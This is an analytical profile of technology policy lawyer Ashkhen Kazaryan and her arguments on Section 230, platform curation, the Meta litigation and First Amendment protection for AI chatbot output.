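# Ashkhen Kazaryan: her career and her arguments on online speech, platform liability and AI

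## Her career and the two laws at its centre

Ashkhen Kazaryan, who also goes by Ash, is a technology policy lawyer in the United States. She is a senior legal fellow at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. Her best-known work defends the shield that American law gives websites that carry other people's speech. More recently, she has argued that constitutional protection for speech extends to what AI chatbots produce. She studied law in Moscow and at Yale, spent four years at a libertarian-leaning think tank in Washington, and then worked for about two years at Meta, the owner of Facebook.

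### The First Amendment and Section 230

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops government from restricting speech, but it does not bind private companies. An author can challenge a city council's ban on a pamphlet in court, but has no First Amendment claim against Facebook for deleting a post. When Freedom Forum, a foundation that promotes the First Amendment, interviewed Kazaryan in early 2025, she said the most common misconception Americans have about the amendment is that it does bind private companies. Case law supports her. In Manhattan v. Halleck (2019), a case about public access cable channels, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not bind a private body merely because it hosts other people's speech. Lower courts have reached the same result for internet platforms, as Kazaryan noted in *Section 230* (2020), a chapter she wrote with Szóka, the founder of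 TechFreedom, her employer at the time.

The First Amendment also protects companies from government. In Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974), the Supreme Court held that the state may not override a newspaper's editorial judgment about what to print. Lawyers use the term "editorial discretion" for the freedom to choose which speech to publish, omit, rank or highlight. Much of Kazaryan's work applies this principle to companies that run websites.

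Section 230, a 1996 statute, is best understood as a reaction to two court rulings about early online services. In Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), a federal court in New York found CompuServe not liable for defamatory material it carried because nobody had given the company adequate notice of it. Four years later, in Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy, a New York state court let a brokerage firm's defamation claim proceed against Prodigy over posts on its bulletin board. The court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it tried to moderate its boards. Arnold & Porter's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (2022) explains that this kind of liability extended to every third-party post on a service, including those that nobody had moderated. A company that removed some bad posts therefore faced a greater risk of liability than one that removed none.

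Szóka and Kazaryan argue that Section 230 got rid of the rules from both Stratton Oakmont and Cubby, though people often describe it as having overturned the first and kept the second. Their reasoning is persuasive. Cubby implied that a service would become liable once it knew about a defamatory post, which gave companies a reason not to look for such posts.

The statute has two main provisions. Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" (a broad term that includes websites, apps and their hosting companies) as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Under subsection (c)(2), a provider is not liable for removing or restricting, in good faith, material that it considers objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material. Subsection (c)(2) also covers people who make filtering tools, such as parental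 controls. Federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law and certain sex-trafficking laws still apply to websites despite these protections.

Protection under (c)(1) depends on who provided the content. The statute's term is *information content provider*, meaning anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content. The shield does not cover a service's own content, and a service can be the content provider for one item on a page but not for the item next to it. In Szóka and Kazaryan's example, Twitter was the content provider of the warning labels it attached to some of President Trump's tweets, but Trump remained the content provider of the tweets themselves.

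A site can correct the spelling in a user's post and keep its protection, but it loses that protection if it deletes the word "not" from "he did not steal the artwork", because the edit makes the post libellous. The example comes from the Ninth Circuit's 2008 Roommates decision, in which a housing site lost protection for requiring users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and for filtering listings by the answers. Courts now ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

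In practice, when the shield ends a lawsuit matters as much as the fact that it does. A company that can invoke it usually gets the suit dismissed before discovery, the stage when the two sides demand documents and testimony from each other and incur most of their costs. In *The United States' Approach to "Platform" Regulation*, the law professor Eric Goldman counts Section 230, the constitutional protection of speech and press, and the limits on state regulation of the internet as the key features of American law in this field.

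### Moscow and Yale

Kazaryan earned her law degree with highest honours from Lomonosov Moscow State University in 2012 and was a Fox Fellow at Yale in 2013–14, according to Stand Together Trust's *Ash Kazaryan*, the fullest dated record of her career. Before she entered Yale Law School, she worked as the leading legal analyst at Russia's specialised court for intellectual property. There she drafted decisions for the court's Presidium, including precedents on trademarks and on "information intermediaries" (services that carry other people's material), according to *Ashkhen Kazaryan*, her guest page on the talk show Point of View. She had therefore already worked on intermediary liability, the question of when a service is legally responsible for content someone else created, in a legal system with no equivalent of the First Amendment tradition.

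She received a master of law degree from Yale in 2016 and edited three of the school's journals, including one on law and technology. At the same time, she was writing a doctorate at Moscow State on the legal regulation of art markets. Her biographies from the TechFreedom years onward describe it as in progress, and Freedom Forum still listed it as unfinished in early 2025. Her current biography at The Future of Free Speech, *Ashkhen Kazaryan*, does not mention it.

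### TechFreedom, 2016 to 2020

In July 2016 Kazaryan joined TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank that Berin Szóka had founded five years earlier. It files briefs, writes to lawmakers and testifies at hearings, mostly against new regulation. InfluenceWatch's *TechFreedom* lists Google and Facebook among the group's supporters, and the Charles Koch Institute and the National Association of Broadcasters among its donors in 2019. TechFreedom's revenue in 2020 was about $1.26 million. InfluenceWatch does not list the amount each donor gave, so it is hard to tell how much TechFreedom depended on the technology companies.

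Kazaryan was still a legal fellow at TechFreedom when it issued the press release *Ambitious Surveillance Reform Bill Introduced in Senate* (2017), although her later biographies describe her as director of civil liberties for her whole time there. As director she also ran outreach and coalition building, and she hosted the organisation's *Tech Policy Podcast*.

The press release concerned government surveillance, which was a large part of her early work. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows US agencies to collect the communications of foreign targets, and they also pick up messages from Americans who are in touch with those targets. Kazaryan objected that the FBI and local police could search the resulting database for Americans' messages in ordinary domestic investigations. She backed the USA RIGHTS Act because it would have required a warrant for such searches.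 In January 2018, TechFreedom was among 44 organisations that urged the House to add the bill's reforms to the renewal of Section 702, in a letter published by Demand Progress (2018).

By 2019 Section 230 had become the more pressing issue. Politicians on the left thought platforms removed too little content, and many on the right thought they removed too much. On 11 July TechFreedom released seven principles for lawmakers considering changes to the statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Section 230* (2019). The document, *Liability for User-Generated Content Online* (2019), carries the names of 53 individuals, mostly academics, and 28 organisations. Szóka signed it personally, but Kazaryan did not. Coalition work was part of her job, however, and she and Szóka later cited the document as their own.

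The first principle is that whoever creates content bears primary responsibility for it. Another is that the law should not require "neutrality" from websites, because there is no neutral way to publish. Even a feed in reverse chronological order favours recent posts over good ones. The signatories also argued that an established firm can afford to defend meritless lawsuits and a start-up often can't, so a rule that Congress designs for the largest companies may protect them from competition. This is a good reply to people who call Section 230 a subsidy to "Big Tech", but a weaker one to anyone who would change the rule only for the largest companies and leave small services alone.

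In March 2020 TechFreedom (2020) wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee opposing the EARN IT Act, a bill on child sexual abuse material. The letter was in the organisation's name, and how much of it Kazaryan drafted is not public. The bill would have exposed online services to state prosecution and civil suits over such material, and lowered the standard for liability from actual knowledge to recklessness. Services could "earn" back their Section 230 protection by certifying that they followed best practices from a government commission.

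TechFreedom's most interesting objection was that this might help offenders go free. The reasoning runs through the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government and by private parties acting on its behalf:

- Online services search their users' files and report abuse material to a national clearing house. Because they do so voluntarily, they need no warrant.
- If the government effectively orders the searches, a court may decide that the companies are acting as its agents.
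- Searches without a warrant would then be unconstitutional, and people convicted on the evidence could have their convictions thrown out.

TechFreedom thought that making a vital legal protection conditional on "best practices" came close enough to an order to create this risk. That was a prediction about what courts would do, and it may have been right, but it is weakened by the bill's exclusion of content filtering from what the best practices could cover, which TechFreedom noted in its letter. The objection about encryption was more straightforward. A company that could face ruinous lawsuits for offering strong encryption might stop offering it, even if no official asked it to. TechFreedom had, however, supported a 2018 House bill that created a federal crime of facilitating online prostitution, because the bill left Section 230 as it was.

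Kazaryan made a shorter version of the encryption and privacy objections under her own name in a chapter she wrote with Szóka, dated 11 November 2020, which is her most substantial publication from these years. It appeared in the Global Antitrust Institute's *Report on the Digital Economy*, according to Tech Policy Podcast's *Section 230, Antitrust, and Consumer Protection* (2020). President Trump had signed an executive order against Section 230 in May 2020. His administration wanted the Federal Communications Commission to reinterpret the statute, and Republicans sought ways to use antitrust and consumer protection law against companies they believed moderated with a political bias.

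Szóka and Kazaryan answered that this could not work even if Section 230 disappeared. The First Amendment already protects a website's decision to remove a post, and in their account Section 230 is only a faster way to reach the same result. They compared it to state laws that let defendants get lawsuits dismissed when the suits are really meant to silence critics. Without Section 230, companies would still win these cases but would spend much more on lawyers.

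They accepted that antitrust law can apply when a company refuses business for reasons unrelated to content. In Lorain Journal v. United States (1951), a newspaper had refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a rival radio station. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied, since the refusal had nothing to do with what the advertisements contained. By the same logic, they wrote, Facebook would not be protected if it turned away advertisers for also buying from one of Google's networks. They also wrote that Apple was not acting as a publisher when it removed the game *Fortnite* from its App Store for getting around Apple's 30% fee.

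Szóka and Kazaryan's main example on consumer protection was Fox News. In 2004 two advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to treat the slogan "Fair and Balanced" as deceptive advertising, and the chairman declined because he could not judge the slogan without judging the news. Szóka and Kazaryan applied this reasoning to social media companies' promises of political neutrality. I think they took it too far when they put the 2018 testimony of Twitter's chief executive, that the company did not use political ideology to make any decisions, on the same level as YouTube's statement that everyone deserves to have a voice. YouTube's statement is a slogan, whereas the Twitter testimony is a factual denial that internal documents could in principle show to be false.

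The larger claim, that Section 230 protects about as much as the First Amendment does, also needs a qualification. It is plausible for posts that a company takes down. For posts that a company leaves up, the chapter's own history points the other way: Cubby implied liability for a service that knew about a defamatory post, and Section 230 removed that liability. So for a site that ignores a justified complaint, repeal could change who wins, and not merely how long winning takes. (Readers who go to the chapter should also know that in two places it has "information content provider" where the argument requires "interactive computer service", which reverses the meaning.)

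### Meta, Stand Together and the fellowships

Kazaryan moved to Facebook in November 2020 and stayed for about two years, according to WashingTech Podcast's *Ashkhen Kazaryan* (2022). She was a content policy manager on the content regulation team, responsible for North and Latin America. She was also the company's policy lead on Section 230. Little is public about what she wrote or advised there, since her biographies list her title, region and subject but no documents.

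Readers may weigh the fact that for two years Kazaryan's job was to handle Section 230 policy for Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021 and relies on that law in court. The chapter shows that she held her public position before she took the job, but TechFreedom already counted Facebook among its supporters when she wrote the chapter.

She next became senior fellow for free speech and peace at Stand Together, a philanthropic organisation founded by the businessman Charles Koch. Stand Together had signed the 2019 principles, and its grant-making arm, Stand Together Trust, supports TechFreedom. Her job was to develop and carry out its strategy for defending free speech online and promoting what it called a culture of pluralism. Here too, the public record is mostly job descriptions. She still held the post in November 2024, when Project Liberty's *Ashkhen Kazaryan* announced her as a speaker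 at a Washington summit. That autumn she was also a visiting fellow at Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Ashkhen Kazaryan*.

By early 2025 she had become fellow for the First Amendment at Freedom Forum and senior legal fellow at The Future of Free Speech. The second is her main job, in which she leads projects on free expression and writes commentary. The organisation's recent filings include comments to the Federal Communications Commission about ABC's broadcast licences and the talk show *The View*, and a comment to the Federal Trade Commission on AI. She has also returned as a guest to her old podcast, Tech Policy Podcast, where she defended recommendation algorithms in the episode *Algorithms Rule the Internet (and Ash Feels Fine)*. She published a paper on these algorithms in 2025.

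### How AI entered her work

Kazaryan's speaker biographies are promotional, but organisations reissue them every year or two, so they roughly record what she wanted people to consult her about. The earliest, the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Ashkhen Kazaryan*, describes her as a legal fellow at TechFreedom who works on free speech, privacy and limits on government surveillance. Point of View's page, from her time as director, adds artificial intelligence and the sharing economy. The biographies from WashingTech Podcast in 2022 and Stand Together Trust in 2024 drop AI and share a nearly identical sentence, which lists free speech, content moderation, surveillance reform and "the intersection of constitutional rights and technology".

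In 2025, Stand Together's *Ashkhen Kazaryan* has a new biography of her for the same series of events as the year before. It describes her as an expert in First Amendment law who specialises in digital free speech and artificial intelligence, and omits surveillance, which every earlier version had included.

The 2024 text is largely the 2022 text with a new employer at the top, so the gap does not show that she had no interest in AI for two or more years. The change in 2025 does match what she was doing at the time. Federalist Society's *Ashkhen Kazaryan*, a speaker page at the conservative and libertarian lawyers' association, lists a panel from around the change of government on what the next administration should do about AI, and another from early 2025 on the Stargate investment project and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

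In the Freedom Forum interview from the same months, she described generative AI as the latest in a series of new media that included the printing press, broadcast radio and the internet. She said government had tried to reassert control with each one, and courts had struck the attempts down "time and again". Radio fits this account poorly, because in 1969 the Supreme Court upheld the Fairness Doctrine, which obliged broadcasters to air opposing views. Her chapter with Szóka discusses that ruling as a special rule for broadcasting. The internet fits it better, because in Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union (1997) the Court declined to extend the broadcasting rule and gave online speech the same protection as print.

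## Her defence of Section 230 and recommendation algorithms

Kazaryan's fullest account of how the First Amendment and Section 230 apply to social media feeds is *I Built This Algo Brick by Brick* (2025), a policy paper for The Future of Free Speech. The title is a joke people post on TikTok and Instagram when the app shows them something they like but never searched for, meaning that their own clicks and pauses taught the app to show it. The paper defends algorithmic curation, the use of software to filter, rank, recommend, demote or remove posts. She argues that the First Amendment protects curation and that Section 230 makes it affordable.

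Her opponents include the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the political scientist Allison Stanger and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. In *Sunset and Renew*, an October 2024 essay for Harvard's Ash Center, they argued that Section 230 should protect human speech but not "algorithmic virality". A platform could then be protected for hosting a post but not for spreading it widely. Kazaryan thinks nobody can separate hosting a post from spreading it.

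### Ranking as a choice about speech

Kazaryan argues that users upload millions of posts, so a platform has to put them in some order, and that order reflects someone's view of what is worth seeing. She points out that the Supreme Court has long protected such choices, beginning with a newspaper's in Tornillo. In 1986 it struck down an order requiring a Californian utility to include a third party's messages in its billing envelopes. In Hurley (1995), it let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a gay, lesbian and bisexual group.

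In Hurley, probably her most useful precedent, the organisers of a parade had let in almost everyone who applied, and the Court still treated the parade as their expression. A platform that carries nearly everything and removes a little is in a similar position. Her use of 303 Creative (2023), about a web designer who did not want to make wedding sites for same-sex couples, is less convincing because the designer would have created those sites herself.

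The Court has also upheld some duties to host other people. California could require a shopping centre to admit leafleters, and Congress could deny federal money to law schools that did not admit military recruiters. In both cases the Court found that the host's choice of whom to let in did not express anything. So the constitutional question about a feed is whether its ranking expresses something.

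Moody v. NetChoice (2024) is the Court's main answer so far. Texas and Florida had passed laws limiting how large platforms could moderate users' posts. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage are expressive products, because the companies choose which posts to display and how. The Court sent both cases back without striking down either law, because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Kazaryan acknowledges this, but then describes the discussion of feeds as something the Court "held". Justice Alito, who agreed only with the result, called that discussion nonbinding.

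### What Section 230 adds

Kazaryan presents Section 230 as what makes curation possible "without constant legal peril". She relies on three appeals court decisions:

- In Zeran v. AOL (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that AOL was not liable for a user's false posts even after the victim had told the company about them.
- In Dyroff v. Ultimate Software (2019), a man died after buying drugs through a website that had recommended groups to him and notified him of replies. The Ninth Circuit held that these features only helped deliver what other users had written.
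- In Force v. Facebook (2019), victims of Hamas attacks argued that Facebook's algorithms had promoted the group's content. The Second Circuit held that arranging and distributing posts is part of publishing them.

She also cites Barnes v. Yahoo! (2009), but gets it partly wrong. She writes that Yahoo could not be sued for failing to remove harmful posts even after it allegedly promised to. The Ninth Circuit rejected the negligence claim, but it let the plaintiff pursue a claim that Yahoo had broken its promise. A company can therefore lose Section 230 protection by making promises, which matters for platforms that advertise how safe they are.

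Kazaryan predicts that without Section 230, some platforms would remove lawful but controversial posts to avoid lawsuits, others would stop moderating because any moderation might create liability, and start-ups might avoid hosting speech at all. She supports this mostly with other advocates' predictions, but copyright law provides some evidence from experience. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a site that wants protection from copyright claims must remove material when it receives a valid notice. At a Cato Institute event in February 2026, she said that people with more money and power were abusing this system. SiliconANGLE's *Internet under fire* (2026), which reported the remark, added that such notices had targeted legitimate stories from several news organisations, including SiliconANGLE.

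That is decent evidence for over-removal. The prediction of under-removal is weaker, both because it assumes that courts would go back to punishing companies for moderating and because advertisers and users would still object to a site full of abuse.

### Anderson v. TikTok

The decision that worries Kazaryan most arose from the death of Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old girl who died in 2021 attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had shown her a video of the challenge on its main recommendation feed, the For You Page. Her mother sued TikTok for negligence and for a defective product, and a trial court dismissed the case under Section 230.

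The Third Circuit reversed in August 2024. It started from Moody, in which the Supreme Court had said that platforms engage in their own expression when they curate other people's posts. Because Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, the Third Circuit concluded that it did not protect TikTok's recommendation, which was TikTok's own speech. In a footnote, the court stressed that the girl had not asked for the video. If she had found it through the search function, the court said, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's content.

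Kazaryan overstates this ruling when she writes that under it "the platform is liable". The court decided only that Section 230 did not end the case. It did not decide whether TikTok was negligent, whether the recommendation caused the death, or whether the First Amendment protects TikTok anyway. The First Amendment defence could be strong. In Herceg v. Hustler (1987), a 14-year-old boy had died after reading a magazine article about a similar practice, and the Fifth Circuit threw out a verdict against the magazine on First Amendment grounds.

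Her main reply is that the court confused presenting content with creating it. TikTok did not film or edit the challenge video. If the lawsuit is about the video, TikTok should win under the material contribution test from Roommates.

But the Third Circuit treated TikTok's recommendation as a separate piece of speech and never said that TikTok had contributed to the video, so Kazaryan needs to show that the lawsuit was about the video and not the recommendation. She can do so, because if TikTok had recommended a cooking video, there would have been no injury and no lawsuit. The claim depends on what a stranger put in the video, and holding TikTok responsible for passing it on looks a lot like treating it as the publisher. The Fourth Circuit reasoned along these lines in M.P. v. Meta (2025), when it rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the man who murdered nine people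 at a church in Charleston.

She also argues that no workable line exists between hosting and recommending, and that after Anderson even a chronological list could lead to a lawsuit. The footnote about search suggests otherwise, because it distinguishes what a user asked for from what the platform recommended unprompted. That distinction will be hard to apply in some cases, such as a feed of accounts the user follows, but it leaves room for Section 230 to protect much of what platforms do.

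### Editor under one law, not speaker under the other

The harder question is whether a platform can call its feed its own expression when a state regulates it, but other people's speech when a victim sues. The Third Circuit thought it could not. Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, replies that the two laws address different questions. A company's arrangement of posts can be its own expression while each post remains the speech of whoever wrote it, just as an editor's selection of poems for an anthology is the editor's own work even though other people wrote the poems.

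The text of Section 230 favours Calvert's view. Its ban on treating a service as a "publisher" would protect very little if it stopped applying whenever the service did what publishers do. Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to review a Nevada case, adds that the statute defines covered services to include providers of software that can "pick", "choose" and "organize" content. Meta is a party to the case and Kazaryan's former employer, but anyone can check the definition in the statute.

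A platform can therefore claim both protections without contradiction, at least when the harm comes from what a post contains. Section 230 is a weaker defence against Nevada's claim that endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications make teenagers spend more time on Meta's services, because that claim concerns the design and depends much less on what any particular post says.

Nevada's supreme court held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment protects these features. Meta objects that the court treated them as Meta's own choices under Section 230 and then as not expressive enough for the First Amendment, and says that both conclusions "cannot be right". Both can be right, because a company can be responsible for something that expresses nothing, as a bookshop owner is for a loose stair. For First Amendment protection, Meta would have to show that endless scrolling is more like a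 newspaper's layout than like the stair. The New York appeals court in Patterson v. Meta (2025) accepted an argument of that kind, holding that every method of displaying content involves editorial judgement.

### Feeds that follow the user

The majority in Moody left open how to treat algorithms that respond only to user behaviour. Kazaryan says Justice Barrett "did briefly acknowledge" this edge case, and she calls the opening "narrow and mostly theoretical". But the words she quotes from Barrett come from footnote 5 of Kagan's majority opinion, where the Court said it was not dealing with feeds that "respond solely to how users act online" and ignore independent content standards. Barrett raised the same problem in her concurrence, and the footnote cites her.

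Kazaryan's description of the feed comes close to the case Moody left open. She writes that users train the system "through every click, scroll, and pause", and in the title she credits them with building it. If the feed depended only on users' behaviour, Moody would not settle whether the First Amendment protects the result. She responds that people at the company write the policies and set the priorities that the algorithm carries out.

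This argument is right about removing or demoting posts that break a platform's rules. It is less clearly right about ranking the permitted posts, where a model may simply predict which ones will hold a user's attention. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), which Kazaryan also cites, the Supreme Court described recommendation algorithms as agnostic about content when it held that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack. That description helps a platform accused of promoting harmful content, but it weakens a platform's claim that its ranking expresses a point of view.

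Calvert's argument does not solve this problem, because it assumes that the feed is expressive. At least one judge has ruled that some feeds are not. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, Judge Davila held in Meta v. Bonta, a federal case in California, that the platforms' algorithms were not protected expression. The companies have appealed, and a ruling on whether feeds are expressive could cover a large share of what people see on social media.

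### Letting users choose the filter

Instead of regulation, Kazaryan proposes giving users more control. Platforms could let people choose among competing recommendation services. They could also label posts to show which communities endorse or dispute them, or whether agreement with a post extends beyond one narrow group. She cites an essay co-written by Tang for the labelling ideas, though she argues against Tang and others on Section 230.

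She is most hopeful about middleware, meaning independent tools that users add to a platform to filter, rank or interpret posts according to their own values. Someone might subscribe to a filter from a church or a newspaper and see Instagram posts in the order it sets. She warns that Anderson would discourage middleware, because a company that recommends a harmful post could face the same kind of lawsuit as TikTok. This is a fair point about tools that rank posts, but tools that only block them have separate protection under subsection (c)(2).

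The more serious obstacle is that middleware needs access to the platform, and large platforms have little reason to grant it. In 2025 Missouri's attorney general proposed a rule that would require them to let users choose an outside moderator. Kazaryan lists his proposal among the government actions that threaten the existing legal framework. This fits her view of editorial discretion, but it means her preferred solution depends on platforms granting access voluntarily.

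### The video about Rand Paul

In January 2026 Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, a libertarian Republican who had defended Section 230, wrote in the New York Post that he had changed his mind. A YouTube video had falsely accused him of taking money from Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. According to Fox News, Paul told Google that the video was defamatory and put his life in danger, and Google replied that it does not investigate whether accusations are true. The uploader later removed the video under threat of legal action. Paul now wanted Google to be liable at least once it learned of the defamation. He also thought it hypocritical that platforms had removed his statements about COVID-19 as false.

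Kazaryan answered Rand Paul in the Techdirt article *Section 230 Didn't Fail Rand Paul*. She wrote that private companies may moderate inconsistently and that Paul's remedy is to sue the person who made the video accusing him. As a public official, he would have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the accusation was false or seriously doubted that it was true. She also asked who would decide what is false, and how quickly, if platforms faced lawsuits for leaving posts up.

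Under Paul's rule, Google would receive a letter from a senator denying the accusation in the video. Google has no good way to tell whether he is being honest. It might well win at trial, since a denial alone rarely proves actual malice, but a trial costs far more than one video earns, so Google would probably delete the video. A senator who really had taken the money could send the same letter and get the same result. This is a strong reason to reject liability based on notice alone, and it fits what Kazaryan says about copyright takedowns.

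Her own remedy, pursuing the uploader, also has limits. Paul had already done so successfully, but copies of the video remained. In a passage that a reader quoted under her article, he wrote that it was still circulating widely and that the damage was hard to reverse. Each copy may have a different poster, perhaps anonymous or abroad. Even winning in court may not get the material removed. In Hassell v. Bird (2018), a divided California Supreme Court ruled that Yelp did not have to obey an order to remove reviews that a trial court had found defamatory.

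Kazaryan does not address copies of a defamatory post. One possible compromise would require platforms to remove a post, and identical copies, once a court rules it defamatory. A judge would then answer her question about who decides, and an angry letter would have no legal force. The victim would still need the time and money to sue, which a senator is more likely to have than most people.

### The Meta trial in Oakland

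Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023 over child safety and privacy. When the trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, four of them were seeking changes to Facebook and Instagram and a penalty that could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, according to The Journal's *Meta Platforms faces pivotal trial as opening statements begin in California* (2026). In remarks to POLITICO, which The Future of Free Speech republished, Kazaryan warned against a "product meeting in the courtroom", arguing that judges and juries should not design how people communicate online. She also feared that one ruling would push companies to switch features off for everyone or run different versions in different places.

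Meta settled with 47 states on 26 August, before the court got that far, as Ortutay and Chan reported for the Associated Press. It owes $12.19 billion over ten years, and the total rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The California Attorney General's list of design changes for users under 18 includes a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m. that only a parent can lift, a ban on showing like counts, and the option of a non-personalised feed.

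This partly supports her concern. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit struck down a California rule that hid like counts from minors by default, because it regulated speech based on its content. The states have now obtained a stricter version through a lawsuit, without a court deciding whether it is constitutional. But Meta agreed to the terms, and a single deal with 47 states is closer to a national standard than to the patchwork she feared. According to a Fortune analysis (2026), the design terms matter more than the money because a protection that is on by default does not rely on a teenager or parent to find it.

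### Where the law stands

The settlement does not directly affect thousands of similar lawsuits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay one woman $6 million, a day after a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The New Mexico verdict rested partly on Meta's own misleading statements about safety, which Section 230 does not cover.

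Appeals courts are moving away from Kazaryan's position as well. In April 2026 Massachusetts's highest court held that Section 230 does not bar the state's claims about Instagram's design, and Nevada's ruling against Meta came two weeks later. The same month, two Ninth Circuit judges wrote in Doe v. Meta that they would exclude personalised algorithms from Section 230's protection.

In August the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, according to MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026). A company in that circuit that fails to get a case dismissed under Section 230 generally can't appeal on that ground immediately, and may have to pay for discovery and a trial first. Even if platforms eventually win, the ruling weakens her claim that the statute keeps curation affordable.

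Meta told the Supreme Court in August that courts are split eight to four in favour of protecting decisions about how to display posts. The split is slightly less neat than Meta claims, because its count puts the Fourth Circuit on the side against platforms, although that court ruled for Meta on algorithms in M.P. The Supreme Court declined to hear M.P. in October 2025, as the ABA Journal reported, and in May 2026 it declined another Section 230 case, against X, according to Mealey's *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA* (2026).

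Congress could make much of this irrelevant by repealing Section 230. Representative Jimmy Patronis's PROTECT Act would repeal it immediately, and a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham would repeal it two years after becoming law. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027. Paul still does not support every new rule for platforms. In October he blocked an attempt to speed the Kids Online Safety Act through the Senate, according to Charles (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks Bipartisan Senate Push to Fast-Track Federal Online Censorship Legislation*.

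## Her argument that AI output is protected speech

Kazaryan thinks the First Amendment protects the answers a chatbot writes, even if they have no human author. This differs from the case of a feed, where the company can claim to be arranging posts that people wrote. She gives her reasons in an explainer for Freedom Forum and, more briefly, in a July 2026 filing to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

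In the explainer, Kazaryan describes AI as a tool with no rights of its own and says the rights belong to the people and companies that make and use it. AI output therefore generally gets the same protection as anything else they create, with the same exceptions, such as defamation. She adds that a platform may be liable for what its own AI tools generate, and that any law requiring labels on AI content must be narrowly tailored, meaning it should not burden more speech than its purpose requires.

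The point about labels is right for broad mandates. In *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, the free speech group FIRE objects to bills in four states that would require a disclosure whenever someone uses AI to create or modify content of any kind. But courts are more lenient about plain factual disclosures in commerce. FIRE cites a federal rule, which an appeals court allowed, requiring meat labels to state the country of origin. A rule requiring a shop's customer service chatbot to identify itself as software seems closer to the meat label than to a notice on every AI-assisted cartoon.

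Kazaryan also makes the protection of AI output sound more settled than it is. Few courts have ruled on it, and in the best-known case the judge declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

### Whose speech is it?

Her two texts contain three arguments for protection, and they cover different things.

The explainer bases its argument mainly on the user's own expression. Someone who makes a cartoon of the president with an image generator is expressing himself, just as he would with a pencil. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, likewise argues that limits on AI can raise serious constitutional issues when they affect human speakers. This argument works well for material that a user directs and then publishes, but not for ordinary questions, because a man who asks a chatbot whether his mole looks cancerous is not expressing himself through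 the answer.

In The Future of Free Speech's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), which she signed, Kazaryan argues that AI developers exercise editorial discretion when they "select training materials, shape model behavior, and set output policies". She cites Moody and Zhang v. Baidu (2014), in which democracy activists sued the Chinese search company for leaving their work out of its American search results. A federal trial court in New York dismissed the suit because it considered the omission an editorial judgement.

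Zhang only partly supports her argument. Baidu had allegedly excluded a known subject on purpose. The closest equivalent in a chatbot is a policy of refusing to discuss some topic, and Zhang is decent authority for protecting such a policy. It is much weaker authority for protecting a sentence that nobody at the company chose or foresaw. As a trial court decision, it also does not bind other judges.

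Her third argument concerns listeners' right to receive information. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. In Stanley v. Georgia (1969), the Court held that a state could not punish a man for having obscene films at home, partly because he had a right to receive information and ideas.

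This argument covers the most output because it doesn't require anyone to have intended a message. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs*, Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute gives the examples of a patient asking about a diagnosis and a tenant asking about her legal rights. TechFreedom, Kazaryan's former employer, takes the same approach in *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, which announces a paper by its lawyer Corbin Barthold.

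The user and developer arguments are harder to combine than Kazaryan suggests. If AI is a tool for the user's expression, the developer resembles a pencil maker, who has no speech interest in what customers draw. The developer argument instead treats the developer as an editor who uses the tool. Kazaryan described algorithms this way on a panel that Hiroki reported, calling them "just tools" that platforms use to exercise editorial discretion. One output can express the views of both user and developer, as a film can express those of its writer and its studio, but a court would still need to know whose expression a particular law restricts.

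### What the developer argument means for training rules

If shaping a model's behaviour is an editorial act, a law about how to train models regulates editorial decisions. Suppose a state requires developers to train chatbots not to encourage suicide or flatter users, and to refuse requests for nerve agent recipes. Each rule identifies the unwanted output by its content, so a court that accepted Kazaryan's premise might apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest.

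Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who also advises the Center for AI Safety, thinks this would block useful safety laws. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) accepts that a ban limited to instructions for the nerve agent VX might survive. But developers control output imprecisely, and users find prompts that get around the controls. He argues that an effective law would therefore need a margin of safety, with penalties that also apply when a model helps someone make tear gas or rat poison. Laws with such margins tend to fare badly under strict scrutiny.

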